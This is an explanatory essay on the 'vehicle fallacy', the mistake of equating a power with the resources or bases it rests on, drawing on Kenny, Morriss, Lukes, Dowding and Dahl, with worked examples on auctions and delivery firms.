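# The vehicle fallacy: confusing power with the resources that ground it

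## What is the difference between a power, its use and its vehicle?

The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of equating a power with what it rests on or works through. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and political theorists have used it to criticize colleagues who measure people's power by counting what they own. The mistake is easiest to make with things we can count, such as money, weapons, votes and computer chips.

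Whisky has the power to intoxicate even while it is sealed in a bottle, and even if the bottle smashes before anyone opens it. Drinking the whisky exercises that power, and the alcohol is its vehicle. A chemist can distil off the alcohol and weigh it, but the power has no weight. The power also exists before the drinking starts, because it consists in what would happen if someone drank the whisky.

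A *power* is an ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone ever uses it, and its *exercise* is its use on some occasion. Its *vehicle* is what it rests on or works through. One kind of vehicle is a *base*, the internal structure that gives a thing its disposition to behave in a certain way. Sugar, for example, dissolves in water because of its molecular structure. Another kind is a *resource*, which an agent holds and could lose or transfer. Money gives a buyer the power to buy but is not part of the buyer's internal structure.

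John Locke defined power in 1690 as being "able to make, or able to receive, any change". Lukes's *Power* (2005) adds the ability to resist change. It treats power as a dispositional concept, so saying that someone has a power means asserting a set of conditional statements about what would happen, in various circumstances, if the power were used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities, which relate an agent to an action, as one kind of power and dispositions as another.

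Dry wood in a fire burns, but a person who has a power, and every external condition for using it, can usually still decide not to. Lukes takes this difference between people's powers and those of fire or whisky from Aristotle, by way of the British philosopher Anthony Kenny. There are exceptions, such as when someone who knows English overhears an English sentence and cannot choose not to understand it. But the use of a person's power usually depends on a decision, which a list of their belongings leaves out.

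Bringing about an outcome is also more than making a difference. The political theorist Peter Morriss argues that power concerns *effecting* things, or accomplishing them, and not merely *affecting* them. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of lecture notes, recounts one of the cases Morriss borrows to make this point, in which a man carelessly shows a full wallet in public and a thief robs him. The man affected the thief through his money, but nobody would say he exercised power over the thief. Morriss treats power over other people, which is what interests most writers on politics, as just one part of the power to get things done.

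### Kenny's two reductions

Kenny set out the distinction between a power, its exercise and its vehicle in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). He complained that philosophers keep trying to reduce powers to something more solid, in two ways that they often confuse. David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise "wholly frivolous", and so reduced powers to their exercise. René Descartes tried to identify all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and so reduced powers to their vehicles.

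Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, defines the vehicle of an ability as the "part or feature" of a thing that enables it to exercise that ability. For example, a car can slow down when the driver touches the pedal, and the vehicle of this ability is the brake mechanism. The vehicle is concrete and more or less tangible, while the ability has no length, breadth or location.

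Kenny's concern is the mind, which he takes to be the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, above all language. Its vehicle is the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Behaviourists, who try to identify the mind with what people visibly do, reduce it to its exercise, and they have trouble explaining the case of a man who has known "Adeste Fideles" by heart for years but never sung it. Materialists who identify the mind with the brain reduce it to its vehicle. Kenny calls this a category mistake, since the brain is a material object and the mind is not an object at all. Elsewhere he warned against the opposite error of treating a power as a thing in its own right, like a second, immaterial mechanism alongside the physical one.

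This argument holds even if brakes are completely reliable. If a mechanic could inspect the mechanism and predict to the metre where the car would stop, the mechanism would still be a lump of metal, which the ability to stop is not.

Three centuries earlier, Thomas Hobbes had defined power in a way that reduced it to its vehicles. In *Leviathan* (1651), a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Read literally, this makes the means and the power the same thing. A defender could answer that something is a *means* to a good only if it would help to obtain it, so the definition already includes the idea of ability. That may be right, but then counting a person's means settles nothing until somebody has shown that they would work. Hobbes also counted natural endowments, such as strength and eloquence, as power, along with riches, reputation and friends. Kenny's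 examples of vehicles all resemble a strong arm, but the political theorists who borrowed the idea applied it to riches.

### The fallacies in political theory

The exercise fallacy, by contrast, confuses a power with its use. In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who governed New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose preferences prevailed in disputes over urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Lukes objects that Dahl and his followers equated power with success in decision-making, so they didn't count a power that nobody used during the study. Such a record would omit a family rich enough to block any plan if no one in town proposed a plan the family would dislike. Lukes admits that the 1974 first edition of his own book also looked only at the exercise of power. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agreed but argued that this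 admission undermines the argument Lukes still wanted to defend.

Morriss brought the vehicle fallacy into the study of politics with *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987; second edition 2002), and also wrote the entries on both fallacies for an *Encyclopedia of Power* (Morriss 2011). In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, the political theorist Keith Dowding (2008) summarizes Morriss as claiming that reducing power to resources commits the vehicle fallacy. Dowding disputes this, arguing that there is no fallacy if the resources are measured relative to how they are distributed.

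Lukes gives the fullest statement of the mistake in social science. People make it, he writes, when they suppose that power must mean whatever goes into operation when someone activates it. Sociologists have thus equated power with wealth and status, and military analysts have equated it with forces and weapons. Lukes replies that "having the means of power is not the same as being powerful", and offers the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq as evidence. Some feminists, including Susan Moller Okin, have treated power as a resource for society to redistribute. Against them he cites the philosopher Amy Allen, who grants that money, weapons, education and self-esteem may all enhance a person's ability to exercise power, but denies that the ability is the same as any of them.

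He also concedes that counting resources "can be a clue" to how power is distributed, just as watching people use power can be evidence that they have it. If so, a sociologist with a table of incomes has evidence about who has power, and the argument is then about how good that evidence is.

Some people go further and equate power with resources, probably in part because resources look like better explanations. Lukes recalls the doctor in Molière who explains the effects of opium by its "dormitive power". The patient learns nothing from this, but would have learned something from a chemist who had found the active substance. A social scientist who hears that the nobility prevailed because it had the power to prevail may be just as dissatisfied, and study the nobility's estates and horses instead. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it becomes a fallacy if the researcher concludes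 that the word "power" meant the estates and horses all along.

The word "power" is still needed because an inventory of resources leaves some questions unanswered. Lukes adopts Morriss's list of three contexts in which people talk about power. In the practical context, people want to know what others could do for them or to them, which is why, as the political theorist Brian Barry observed, the powerful in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. In the moral context, an alibi works by showing that the accused could not have done it, and someone who failed to prevent a disaster can sometimes plead that she was unable to. In the evaluation of whole societies, a critic may ask how far citizens can meet their own needs, or how far they live at the mercy of others. All three contexts concern what people can do, and what they own is relevant so far as it helps to establish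 that.

### From a part to a possession

Lukes quotes Kenny's passage about Hume and Descartes, then moves directly to wealth and weapons, which are a different kind of vehicle from Kenny's. For Kenny, a vehicle is a part or feature of the thing that has the power. The alcohol is in the whisky, the brakes are in the car, and the brain that lets someone speak English is in that person's head. A person's fortune or army is not part of that person in this sense.

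Some vehicles are part of the thing that has the power, and others are possessions. Whisky without its alcohol is hardly whisky, but a man who loses his fortune is the same man, just poorer. Whoever now has the fortune also has a power that he used to have, whereas nobody can take over another person's knowledge of English. When the vehicle is a possession, we also have to ask who holds it now and how securely.

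The other difference is how the vehicle works. Alcohol acts on the body chemically, and although its effects vary between drinkers, the chemistry does not change overnight. You can buy bread with a banknote because a baker will accept it. A gun on the table deters because the person across from its owner believes the owner would fire. If the baker or that person changes their mind, the owner still has the same banknote or gun but less power. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge makes a similar point against theories that ground power in access to resources. He argues that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable causal capacity that does not depend on particular social conditions, and that access to resources does not supply one.

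The line is not perfectly sharp. A mechanic can move the brakes to another car, so the brakes in Kenny's example are somewhat like possessions. Status, which Lukes lists beside wealth, is also hard to place, because people often lose it but cannot transfer it to someone else. Still, most of what political theorists call resources is much closer to possessions.

The label "vehicle fallacy" covers two different claims. One is that power *is* its vehicle. The other is only that the amount of power can be inferred from the amount of the vehicle. Kenny's argument about categories refutes the first claim, whatever the facts about brakes or brains turn out to be. It does not count against the second. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not the temperature either, but people can infer the temperature from it because the link between the two is steady.

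How well a count of resources indicates power depends on how steady the link between them is. For a base the link is often very steady, which is why the strength printed on a whisky label is useful. For a possession it depends on other people's responses, the rules in force and the holder's skill, any of which can change while the count stays the same. A writer might infer who will get their way from a pile of money, missiles or processors. To refute that inference, a critic has to show that the pile is a bad guide in the case at hand. It isn't enough to point out that power is a capacity and a pile is not. Equally, a writer who concedes that the pile is not the power still has to give some reason to think the inference is sound.

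### Ability and ableness

We naturally say that a strong swimmer in a desert can swim, but also that she can't swim there. Morriss uses *ability* for what an agent can do across a range of normal conditions, and *ableness* for what the agent can do in current conditions. The swimmer has the ability to swim but lacks the ableness, although her muscles and training, the base of the power, are the same as they were at the coast.

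Lukes finds the terms artificial and draws the same distinction between "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability. He illustrates context-bound ability with a voter whose vote decides the outcome only because the other votes happen to fall in a particular pattern. If they fell differently, the voter would have the same ballot paper but might not decide the outcome.

Morriss and Lukes disagree over which of the two matters in politics. Morriss holds that social and political power is usually a kind of ableness, a view Lukes calls odd. An example that Fair Start Movement quotes gives Morriss some support. A man named Abel cannot get out of a locked room, and it makes no difference to him whether someone locked him in on purpose or the wind blew the door shut. People who want to know how well a society serves its members want to know what those members can do as things stand, and Abel's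 general ability to walk does not help him leave the room. But what a person can do as things stand may depend on nobody having resisted yet. Lukes points out that ableness is greatest where obstacles are fewest, while the context-transcending kind of power grows with the obstacles an agent could overcome. A general assessing a neighbouring state for the next ten years needs to know about obstacles that have not yet appeared. The right notion seems to depend on who is asking and over what period.

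The distinction also helps explain why moving from bases to resources made so much difference. A base mostly gives its owner an ability, whereas money, in many cases, adds nothing to ability in this sense but a lot to ableness. A penniless traveller has the physical ability to sit in a first-class seat, but he needs the fare to be able to sit in one on this train. One person's ability of this kind does not limit another's, since ten thousand people in a town can know how to swim without making anyone else less skilled. One person's ableness sometimes does limit another's, because opportunities can be scarce. If every passenger on the platform has the fare and one seat is left, only one of them can sit, even though each has as much money as when the train was empty.

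## Is it really a mistake to identify power with its vehicle?

When every passenger can afford the last first-class seat, only one of them can buy it. Morriss would see this as a reason not to equate power with money, while Dowding, whose *Power, Capability and Ableness* is subtitled "The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy", would see it as a reason to count money differently.

Whether someone accused of the vehicle fallacy has made a mistake depends on what they claimed. The claim that power *is* its vehicle can be about meaning ("power" is just another word for resources) or about identity (having a power and having a certain base are the same property, whatever the words mean). The claim about amounts, that anyone who knows how many resources an agent has also knows how much that agent can do, must be judged separately.

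Kenny's point that a brake mechanism is a lump of metal, and an ability is not, does not refute the identity claim. Its defenders identify the car's ability to stop with the property of being built in a certain way, and that property, like an ability, has no length or weight.

### What the word means

The claim about meaning is the easiest to refute. A cook knows what "soluble" means if she knows that sugar disappears into hot tea and sand does not, even if she has never heard of molecules. If the word meant "having a particular molecular structure", nobody could have understood it before chemists worked out that structure, and their finding would have been a truism rather than a discovery. Similarly, people can agree that a man is powerful while wondering whether his power rests on land, blackmail or something else. They can also say without contradiction that a woman has a fortune but can't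 get anything done.

Dowding doesn't identify power with the resources that ground it. In an interview with Boag for *New Philosopher*, he said that he has no definition of power and doubts that science should start with one. Scientists "don't define energy and then go and search for it", he said, but examine phenomena first and decide afterwards what energy is. He did say that power is dispositional, so looking at the power of something requires looking at "its capacities or its resources".

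That "or" matters because a capacity is a power under another name, but a resource is not. Pansardi, a political scientist, finds the same combination in the new edition of *Rational Choice and Political Power*, where Dowding resists any formal definition of power and reduces it to "power-resources". She argues that we still need a concept of power.

A simple reason to agree with her is that anyone listing a person's resources must already use the concept of power to decide what belongs on the list. Money belongs on it, and a stamp collection usually doesn't, unless the stamps are worth enough to sell. Nobody can decide this by examining the money and the stamps alone. They have to ask whether a possession would help its owner bring something about, which is a question about power.

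Anyone who defines power as a list of resources commits the vehicle fallacy, as Hobbes did if we read him literally, but few people define power this way on reflection.

### Could a power be its base all the same?

The philosopher David Armstrong thought that a disposition is identical to its base. On his *identity theory*, the brittleness of a material is its microscopic structure, although it took research to find this out. Much like this, we can understand the phrase "whoever wrote the anonymous letter" without knowing who wrote it. If we learn that the postmaster did, the writer and the postmaster are the same man, even though the phrase never meant "the postmaster".

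The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* identifies four arguments for the theory in Armstrong's work. The most direct one defines brittleness as the property that plays a certain causal role, roughly making a thing shatter when struck. Some microscopic structure in fact plays that role, so brittleness is that structure. Armstrong also appealed to ordinary usage, since people say things like "brittleness has been found to be a sort of molecular pattern", and to economy, since a world with one kind of property is simpler than a world with two. Finally, he argued that a disposition over and above the structure would be mysterious, because it would somehow be directed at a shattering that might never happen.

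But different structures can ground the same disposition. Some things are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. A house of cards is fragile because its large parts are unstable. If fragility were identical with both the irregular structure and the weak bonds, those two would be identical with each other, and they plainly aren't.

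Armstrong allowed that the identity was contingent. He held that brittleness is in fact a particular structure, but that it would have been a different structure if that one had played the same role. In 1982 Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson used this admission against him in an argument adapted from Saul Kripke. They held that the name of a property picks out the same property in every possible situation. So if "brittleness" and the name of the structure pick out one property, they do so in every possible situation, and brittleness could not have been a different structure. Since Armstrong had granted that it could have been, they concluded that brittleness and the structure are two properties.

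One reply is to identify a power's instances, rather than the power itself, with instances of its vehicle. In 1998 Stephen Mumford argued that fragility in general is not identical with any structure, but that this vase's fragility is identical with this vase's structure. The fragility of a house of cards is likewise identical with the arrangement of those cards, which need not resemble the vase's structure. Prior had already objected to this kind of view because she could not see what an "instance" was meant to be if a vase's instance of one property could also be its instance of a different property.

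The retreat also has trouble with things that have two bases at once. J. L. Mackie observed that a piece of cloth can take water into its fibres and also hold water in the spaces between them. The cloth's absorbency can't be identical with each of these features, because they are different features. A defender could say that it is identical with the two together, but if the spaces were sealed, the cloth would still absorb water through its fibres.

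Prior's own view is that to be fragile is to have *some structure or other* that makes a thing break when struck. This easily explains how vases, cards and cloth can all be fragile despite their different structures. But the structure seems to be the whole cause of the breakage, which would mean that the fragility itself causes nothing. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted this result. Other philosophers find it hard to believe, because "it broke because it was fragile" looks like a good explanation.

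Someone who says that whisky's power to intoxicate just *is* its containing alcohol has taken a side in an open dispute in metaphysics. They may be wrong. Multiple grounds are a serious problem for their view, because more than one chemical process can cause intoxication. But they have not made the kind of blunder that someone makes in confusing a word with its definition, and Morriss and Lukes would need much more argument to show that the view is a fallacy.

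It is much less clear that the identity theory helps anyone who wants to equate *people's* power with resources. For one thing, the theory concerns dispositions like brittleness, and people's abilities may not be dispositions of that kind. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* examines two leading accounts of which dispositions they would be, and finds counterexamples to both. The first account is that an ability is a disposition to do something when one chooses, intends or tries to do it. But people exercise their motor skills in scratching their noses without choosing to, and nobody can exercise the ability to play absent-mindedly with her jewellery by trying to. The second is that an ability is a disposition to succeed in what one does. Abilities may still have a base in muscle and brain, but a theory developed for properties like solubility and brittleness needs extra argument before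 it applies to the power of a buyer or a general.

The other obstacle is that money and weapons lie outside the person. Sydney Shoemaker's door key is a comparable case in philosophy. The key has the power to open his front door. If a locksmith fits a different lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. If the power were identical with the key's shape, the key would still have it.

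Some philosophers resist this, saying that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain *type*, a power it still has. Jennifer McKitrick answers that Shoemaker cares about getting through his own front door, and that many other dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut, for example, weighs less on the moon even though their body is the same size.

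Banknotes, ballot papers and titles are like the key, so the powers that go with them cannot be identical with the paper or with holding it. The only reply left to an identity theorist is that the power to open the door might be identical with the structure of the key and lock together, which changes when the locksmith alters the lock. Dowding in effect argues the same about money.

### Dowding's defence of resources

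In a 2003 review of Morriss's book, Dowding argued that alcohol does give whisky its power, and that other factors only fix how much power the whisky has under which conditions. The notes to his 2008 article give more examples. People differ in how strongly a drink affects them, and he thinks some of that variation is inherited. When we call a cup fragile, we have in mind the temperatures at which people handle cups, whereas a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. On this view, alcohol can be responsible for the whisky's power even if the same bottle affects two drinkers differently, but we need to state who is drinking.

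The review also appeals to the purpose of science, arguing that social scientists should look for the properties behind the word "powerful", just as chemists look for the structure behind "soluble" and aren't satisfied with the word alone. Dowding admits in a note to the later article that with sugar it may well be easier to drop the lump in water than to derive the answer from theory. He adds that this isn't so for every case, in the natural or the social sciences. To find out by experiment whether a mining company could break a union, someone would have to persuade the company to try. An investigator who wants to know beforehand has to work from things they can inspect, such as the strike fund, the company's reserves and the labour laws.

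That is a good argument for studying vehicles, but Morriss and Kenny could both accept all of it. Saying that alcohol *gives* whisky its power still treats the alcohol and the power as two things, with a relation between them. To show that power is nothing more than resources, Dowding needs a further step, which he takes in the 2008 article by changing how we measure a resource.

He argues there that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if the measure is relational, because "the power of money is relative to its distribution". A *relational measure of resources* counts a holding relative to what others hold and to the rules in force. For example, it would record that a bidder has 100 dollars in a room where nobody else has more than 60.

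Suppose three people, A, B and C, want to bid for one item. Nobody can borrow, each may bid any sum up to what they hold, and the highest bid wins. A holds 100, and B and C hold 60 each, so A can secure the item by bidding 61, whatever the others do. B then inherits 50 and holds 110. B can now top any bid A can make, so A no longer has the power to secure the item, even though A still holds 100. The table adds four variations.

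| What changes from the original auction | A holds | B holds | C holds | Can A be sure of getting the item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| B inherits 50 | 100 | 110 | 60 | No |
| Everyone's money doubles | 200 | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| A loses 30 | 70 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| B and C may bid jointly | 100 | 60 | 60 | No, because together they can bid 120 |
| The auctioneer draws lots instead | 100 | 60 | 60 | No |

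A holds 100 in four of these six cases but can be sure of getting the item in only one of those four. When A holds only 70, A can be sure of getting it. A's own holding is therefore a poor guide to A's power, even in this simple setting. But every answer in the last column follows from everyone's holdings together with the rules. When each person bids alone and the highest bid wins, A can secure the item if A holds more than B and more than C. When B and C may combine their holdings, A must hold more than their sum.

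Joint bidding also illustrates Dowding's own point that if power depends on the distribution, strategic considerations enter "into the very essence of the concept of power". Nobody in that version of the auction has gained or lost money, but B and C can now act together, and A's power depends on whether they can.

The measure deliberately leaves out what B and C happen to want. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses an earlier definition of Dowding's, on which an agent's power is the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, taken across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. If B holds 60, A gets the item however much B wants it. If B holds 110, A gets it only in the worlds where B doesn't care to pay more than 100. If A wins in the second case because the actual B is indifferent, Dowding would call that luck rather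 than power. The relational measure can therefore distinguish a bidder who is able to win from one who merely does win, which Dahl's record of successes in New Haven could not do.

The verdict on the claim about amounts depends on which amount the writer has counted. Dowding is right that anyone who works from the whole distribution and the rules makes no mistake about the auction, but Morriss is right about anyone who looks only at A's money. The sociologists and military analysts whom Lukes criticized mostly looked at the armies and fortunes of one party at a time.

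### Has Dowding saved the reduction?

Dowding wanted to show that power reduces to resources, not just to measure it reliably, and it is doubtful whether his relational measure still equates power with a resource. A can spend, lose or give away the 100 dollars, but not the fact that B and C hold 60 each, because that fact isn't A's. The measure identifies A's power with a position in a distribution, just as the stubborn identity theorist identified the power of the key with the structure of key and lock together. This keeps the equation true but gives up the idea that made it tempting, that you could find out how powerful people are by finding out what they own.

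Dowding goes further in a note to the 2008 article, saying that we can identify resources with the *game form*, which in game theory means the rules of a game without the players' preferences. A complete game form specifies which moves are open to each player and what outcome follows from each combination of moves. The budgets in the auction are part of it, because they limit the bids. We can work out from a complete game form what A is able to bring about whatever the others do, but this is unsurprising, since the game form already specifies what every player can do. Morriss could object that this account includes power among the resources and then derives power from them.

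Dowding could fairly answer that this is what a successful reduction looks like. "A can outbid B and C" is more informative than "A is powerful", and once we know the first, there is no extra ingredient called power to look for.

In a 2002 paper on whether capitalists rule, Brian Barry rejected the proposal to equate power with resources. Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* that several definitions of power may be equally good, but that his own formulations produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and give empirical research a better foundation. Barry's rejoinder, *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), appeared in the same issue.

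Barry's argument there starts from a shift in Dowding's position. Dowding defines resources as the means of raising and lowering other people's utilities, or making them better or worse off by their own lights. Yet he adds almost at once that people do not necessarily have the power that others attribute to them on this basis. Barry concludes that "power" must now mean something else, the ability to get people to do what you want or to refrain from what you don't want, which is Barry's own definition. The only remaining dispute is over Dowding's wish to turn everything between the means and the ability into "a further 'resource'", which Barry calls obfuscatory and, in any case, infeasible.

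The auction illustrates his worry. Suppose that A has the most money but does not understand how bidding works. We could count knowledge of auctions as a further resource, which A lacks. If instead the auctioneer dislikes A and ignores A's raised hand, we could count the auctioneer's goodwill as a resource too. If analysts may keep adding resources after the event, they will always find that resources match power, and no possible result could show them to be wrong. Equating power with resources in this way would not help anyone predict who will win.

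In practice Dowding's list is shorter than this. In the interview with Boag he takes four kinds of resource from the economist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives (threats and offers), and unconditional incentives, such as a tax on salt that leads manufacturers to use less of it. He then adds reputation, which he admits is controversial. If Dowding sticks to these five kinds, Barry's complaint about obfuscation is too harsh, because such a list could turn out to be wrong.

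The items on the list are odd choices, though, for someone who wants to reduce power to something else. A person has authority when others recognize her as someone to obey or trust. The ability to make a credible threat already looks like a power. Dowding's example of reputation is a schoolboy who never gives in to a bully, until the bully stops because it is no fun any more. The boy's reputation consists in what the bully expects him to do, and he does not possess it as he possesses his lunch money. Lukes and Haglund add that people build reputations by demonstrating power, dealing with other powerful people and gaining access to the media, which itself depends on power. If they are right, an analyst who explains a politician's power by her reputation has partly explained it by her power.

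They also point to powers that exist only because of rules. A judge can sentence a defendant or declare a company bankrupt, but only because rules define what a judge is, just as a player can move a bishop only because of the rules of chess. This helps Dowding up to a point, because his relational measure includes the rules in force, whereas a count of the judge's belongings would miss the power entirely. But the rules give the judge power only while other people go along with them. Menge raises the same objection to theories that ground power in collective acceptance as to those that ground it in resources, so a resource theorist who appeals to the acceptance of rules would still have to answer him.

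The dispute matters for theories of justice, which is partly why Dowding wrote the 2008 article. The economist Amartya Sen holds that we should judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that a just society would equalize resources. These views seem to conflict, because people with the same resources may be able to do very different things with them. Dowding argues that Sen's capabilities reduce to individual power. If power in turn reduces to resources, the two views are closer than they seem. He grants, however, that he uses "resources" more broadly than Dworkin does. The views converge because of this broader usage, so a government following Dworkin would still have to decide whether to give citizens equal sums of money or find out what each could do with them.

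Barry's other complaint, that the project is infeasible, may be the more damaging one. Three numbers and a rule were enough for the auction example only because it ruled out borrowing. Real bidders can borrow. If B has 60 dollars and a bank that might lend more, we should compare A's 100 dollars with whatever B could raise before the bidding ends. That depends on whether B can persuade the bank, which we can't learn from B's bank balance.

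## Why can equal resources give unequal power?

Two bidders who each have 60 dollars have equal resources, but one may be able to borrow more from a bank, and the other may not know how to bid. We can think of a bidder's power as the set of outcomes they can bring about, given their resources, skill and circumstances, so people with the same money can have very different power.

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, gives a reason for treating all power in this way. He argues that all power, including power over other people, is power to do, obtain or hinder something. But he also complains that most definitions of power are circular, because they mention what an agent "can" do, and "can" just means "has the power to". Defining power as the set of outcomes an agent can bring about would be circular too, but the set is still useful for comparing agents. Even without a definition,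 we can see that a firm has more power than its rival if it can do everything the rival can do and something else besides.

Often each of two agents can do things that the other can't. The political scientist Baldwin suggests in *Power and International Relations* that Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea. Ranking the two countries' overall power then means deciding how much each outcome matters, which Lukes thinks always involves value judgements. He can move air by speaking, but that power is trivial, whereas a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot.

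### Owning a resource and using it

In 1957, fifty owners, including the electricity and telephone companies, department stores and Yale University, held nearly a third of New Haven's real property by assessed value. They made up fewer than one in 1,600 of the city's taxpayers. In *Who Governs?* (1961), which Lukes criticized for looking only at the exercise of power, Dahl asked who governs a city where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, status and knowledge are so unequal. He found that the people he called Economic Notables had only limited direct influence on local government, by which he meant success in starting or vetoing policies. Dahl called this a paradox because their economic and social resources seemed superior to everyone else's.

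One of his research questions suggests an answer. He asked how much citizens use their political resources, and whether differences in use lead to differences in influence. A company with 20 million dollars of property that never contacts a councillor may have less influence over the schools than a teacher who attends every meeting.

But there are two ways to explain why the Notables seldom prevailed. Perhaps they could have changed school policy but ignored it because their own children went to school elsewhere. Or perhaps they had money but not power, because they did not know how to win over a school board or a hall full of voters. A record of who prevailed doesn't show whether their wealth was useless in local politics or just unused.

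Skill can also give people with few resources a lot of power. Dahl describes an old view, which he traces to Machiavelli, that a leader who uses his resources to the full is less the agent of others than they are his agents. The "ex-plebes" of New Haven, Dahl's name for politicians who rose from the immigrant working class, had modest social standing but were popular with voters. Their popularity won them office, which gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out, and these gave them influence over what the government did. Anyone who judged power in the city by its largest fortunes would have overlooked them.

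The fifty owners' combined property is also misleading because no single agent held it. A telephone company, a university and a department store would have had to agree on a policy before they could put their joint wealth behind it. Dahl points out that leaders who share objectives can pool their resources, while leaders who disagree can counter one another's efforts to persuade the public. Lukes likewise attributes power to a group only if its members can co-ordinate well enough to act.

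### Bicycles, bank accounts and title deeds

In Amartya Sen's example, a bicycle helps most owners to get around, but it is no use to someone who cannot ride. A *conversion factor* is anything that affects how well a person can turn goods into capabilities. It can be personal, such as health or whether the owner has learned to ride, or external, such as the state of the roads or a custom that stops women from cycling. If Sen's capabilities are a kind of power, as Dowding argued in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, then the same factors affect how much power people get from what they own.

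No single correction for each person can account for these differences, because how much a person gets out of a good varies from one good to another. Halving the count of someone's goods would work only if they got half as much as others out of everything. But a paralysed woman gets nothing from a bicycle and a great deal from a wheelchair, while the reverse is true for the cyclist next door. To compare how well the two neighbours can get about, we have to know which goods each of them has and what each can do with them.

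Some resources work only while an institution honours them. A bank deposit is a promise by the bank. A title deed gives its holder control of a house only if the courts will uphold it and the police will remove a squatter. If two exiles each have a million dollars in the same bank and a court freezes one account, both statements still show a million dollars, but only one exile can use the money to pay a lawyer.

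Resources that depend on legal recognition tend to fail together. A landlord with ten houses in different streets is unlikely to lose them all to fire on the same night, but he could lose control of all ten in a day if a new government stopped recognizing his deeds. A sack of rice will feed its owner whatever the courts decide, although without courts somebody may well steal it.

A resource that depends on an institution is least useful against that institution. A millionaire can use her bank account to outbid a rival for a house, but she would be unwise to rely on it in a struggle with the government that regulates her bank.

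Circumstances can even determine whether something is a resource at all. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) points out that neither oil nor uranium was a power resource before the nineteenth century, since nobody had any use for them. A ruler with an oilfield in 1700 gained no power from it, but his successors did once other people had invented engines.

### Ten lorries and two drivers

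Resources may also be useless without one another. Suppose a lorry carries one tonne and needs one driver, and there is time for only one trip. A firm can then deliver as many tonnes as it has lorries or drivers, whichever is fewer.

| Firm | Lorries | Drivers | Total count | Tonnes it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| South | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| East | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

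North has 50% more resources than South but can deliver only half as much. An obvious remedy is to stop counting a lorry and a driver equally, perhaps by giving drivers more weight because North is so short of them.

No index that gives each resource a fixed positive weight and adds up the results can rank all three firms correctly. Suppose a lorry counts for *a* points and a driver for *b*. South should rank above North, so 4*a* + 4*b* must be more than 10*a* + 2*b*, which means that *b* must be more than 3*a*. South should also rank above East, so 4*a* + 4*b* must be more than 2*a* + 10*b*, which means that *a* must be more than 3*b*. No positive weights meet both requirements.

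Equal resources can give unequal power because the value of one more driver depends on what the firm already has. A new driver lets North deliver one more tonne but adds nothing to what South or East can deliver. An analyst can still work out exactly what each firm can deliver by taking the smaller number from the two columns. The example is therefore a reason to stop adding up resources, but not to stop inferring power from them.

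### Exchanging one resource for another

Now suppose that the firms have time to trade, and that buying or selling a lorry costs or raises the same amount as hiring a driver costs. North can sell four lorries and hire four drivers, giving it six of each and letting it deliver six tonnes. East can do the same in reverse. South already has the right mix and stays at four. Each firm can now deliver half its total count in tonnes, so the count ranks all three correctly. The count was a bad guide before only because the firms could not exchange lorries for drivers in time.

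*Fungibility* is how easily a resource useful for one purpose can serve another, or be exchanged for something that does. Money is highly fungible, because the same euro can pay for a meal or a haircut. Baldwin argues that political resources are much less fungible. The owner of an oilfield can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack will have trouble using that ability to gain leadership of the Third World. He grants that some political resources, such as time, information and a reputation for carrying out threats and promises, are useful in more situations than others.

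For this reason he insists that anyone who attributes power to a state should specify the power's *scope* (which aspects of others' behaviour the state can affect) and its *domain* (which others it can affect). He thinks the same rule applies to resources. We should find out whether an architect is planning a birdhouse or a cathedral before we estimate whether the architect has enough materials.

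Baldwin uses these ideas to explain what he calls the "paradox of unrealized power", the familiar case of a supposedly strong state failing to get its way with a weak one. He compares the strong state to a player who holds a fine bridge hand but is playing poker. People more often say that it had good cards but played them badly, through lack of skill or will. In 1968, for instance, North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a country deter a nuclear attack but be irrelevant to rescuing a ship at short notice. In his later survey, Baldwin adds that such planes may be worse than useless if a situation calls for conventional bombs and there is no time to reload.

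Baldwin distrusts explanations that appeal to skill because they can excuse any estimate of power, however bad. He imagines an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. He argues that if the chance of bungling matters, the analyst should have included it in the original estimate. Some failures also have nothing to do with skill. If a man threatens to beat a masochist, the threat will fail however well he delivers it.

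This is good advice about method, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant, and Baldwin counts skill as one more resource. His own explanation can also be abused, because after any defeat an analyst can say that the loser's resources were the wrong kind for that contest. Either explanation is informative only if the analyst names the contest and judges the players' skill at it before knowing the result.

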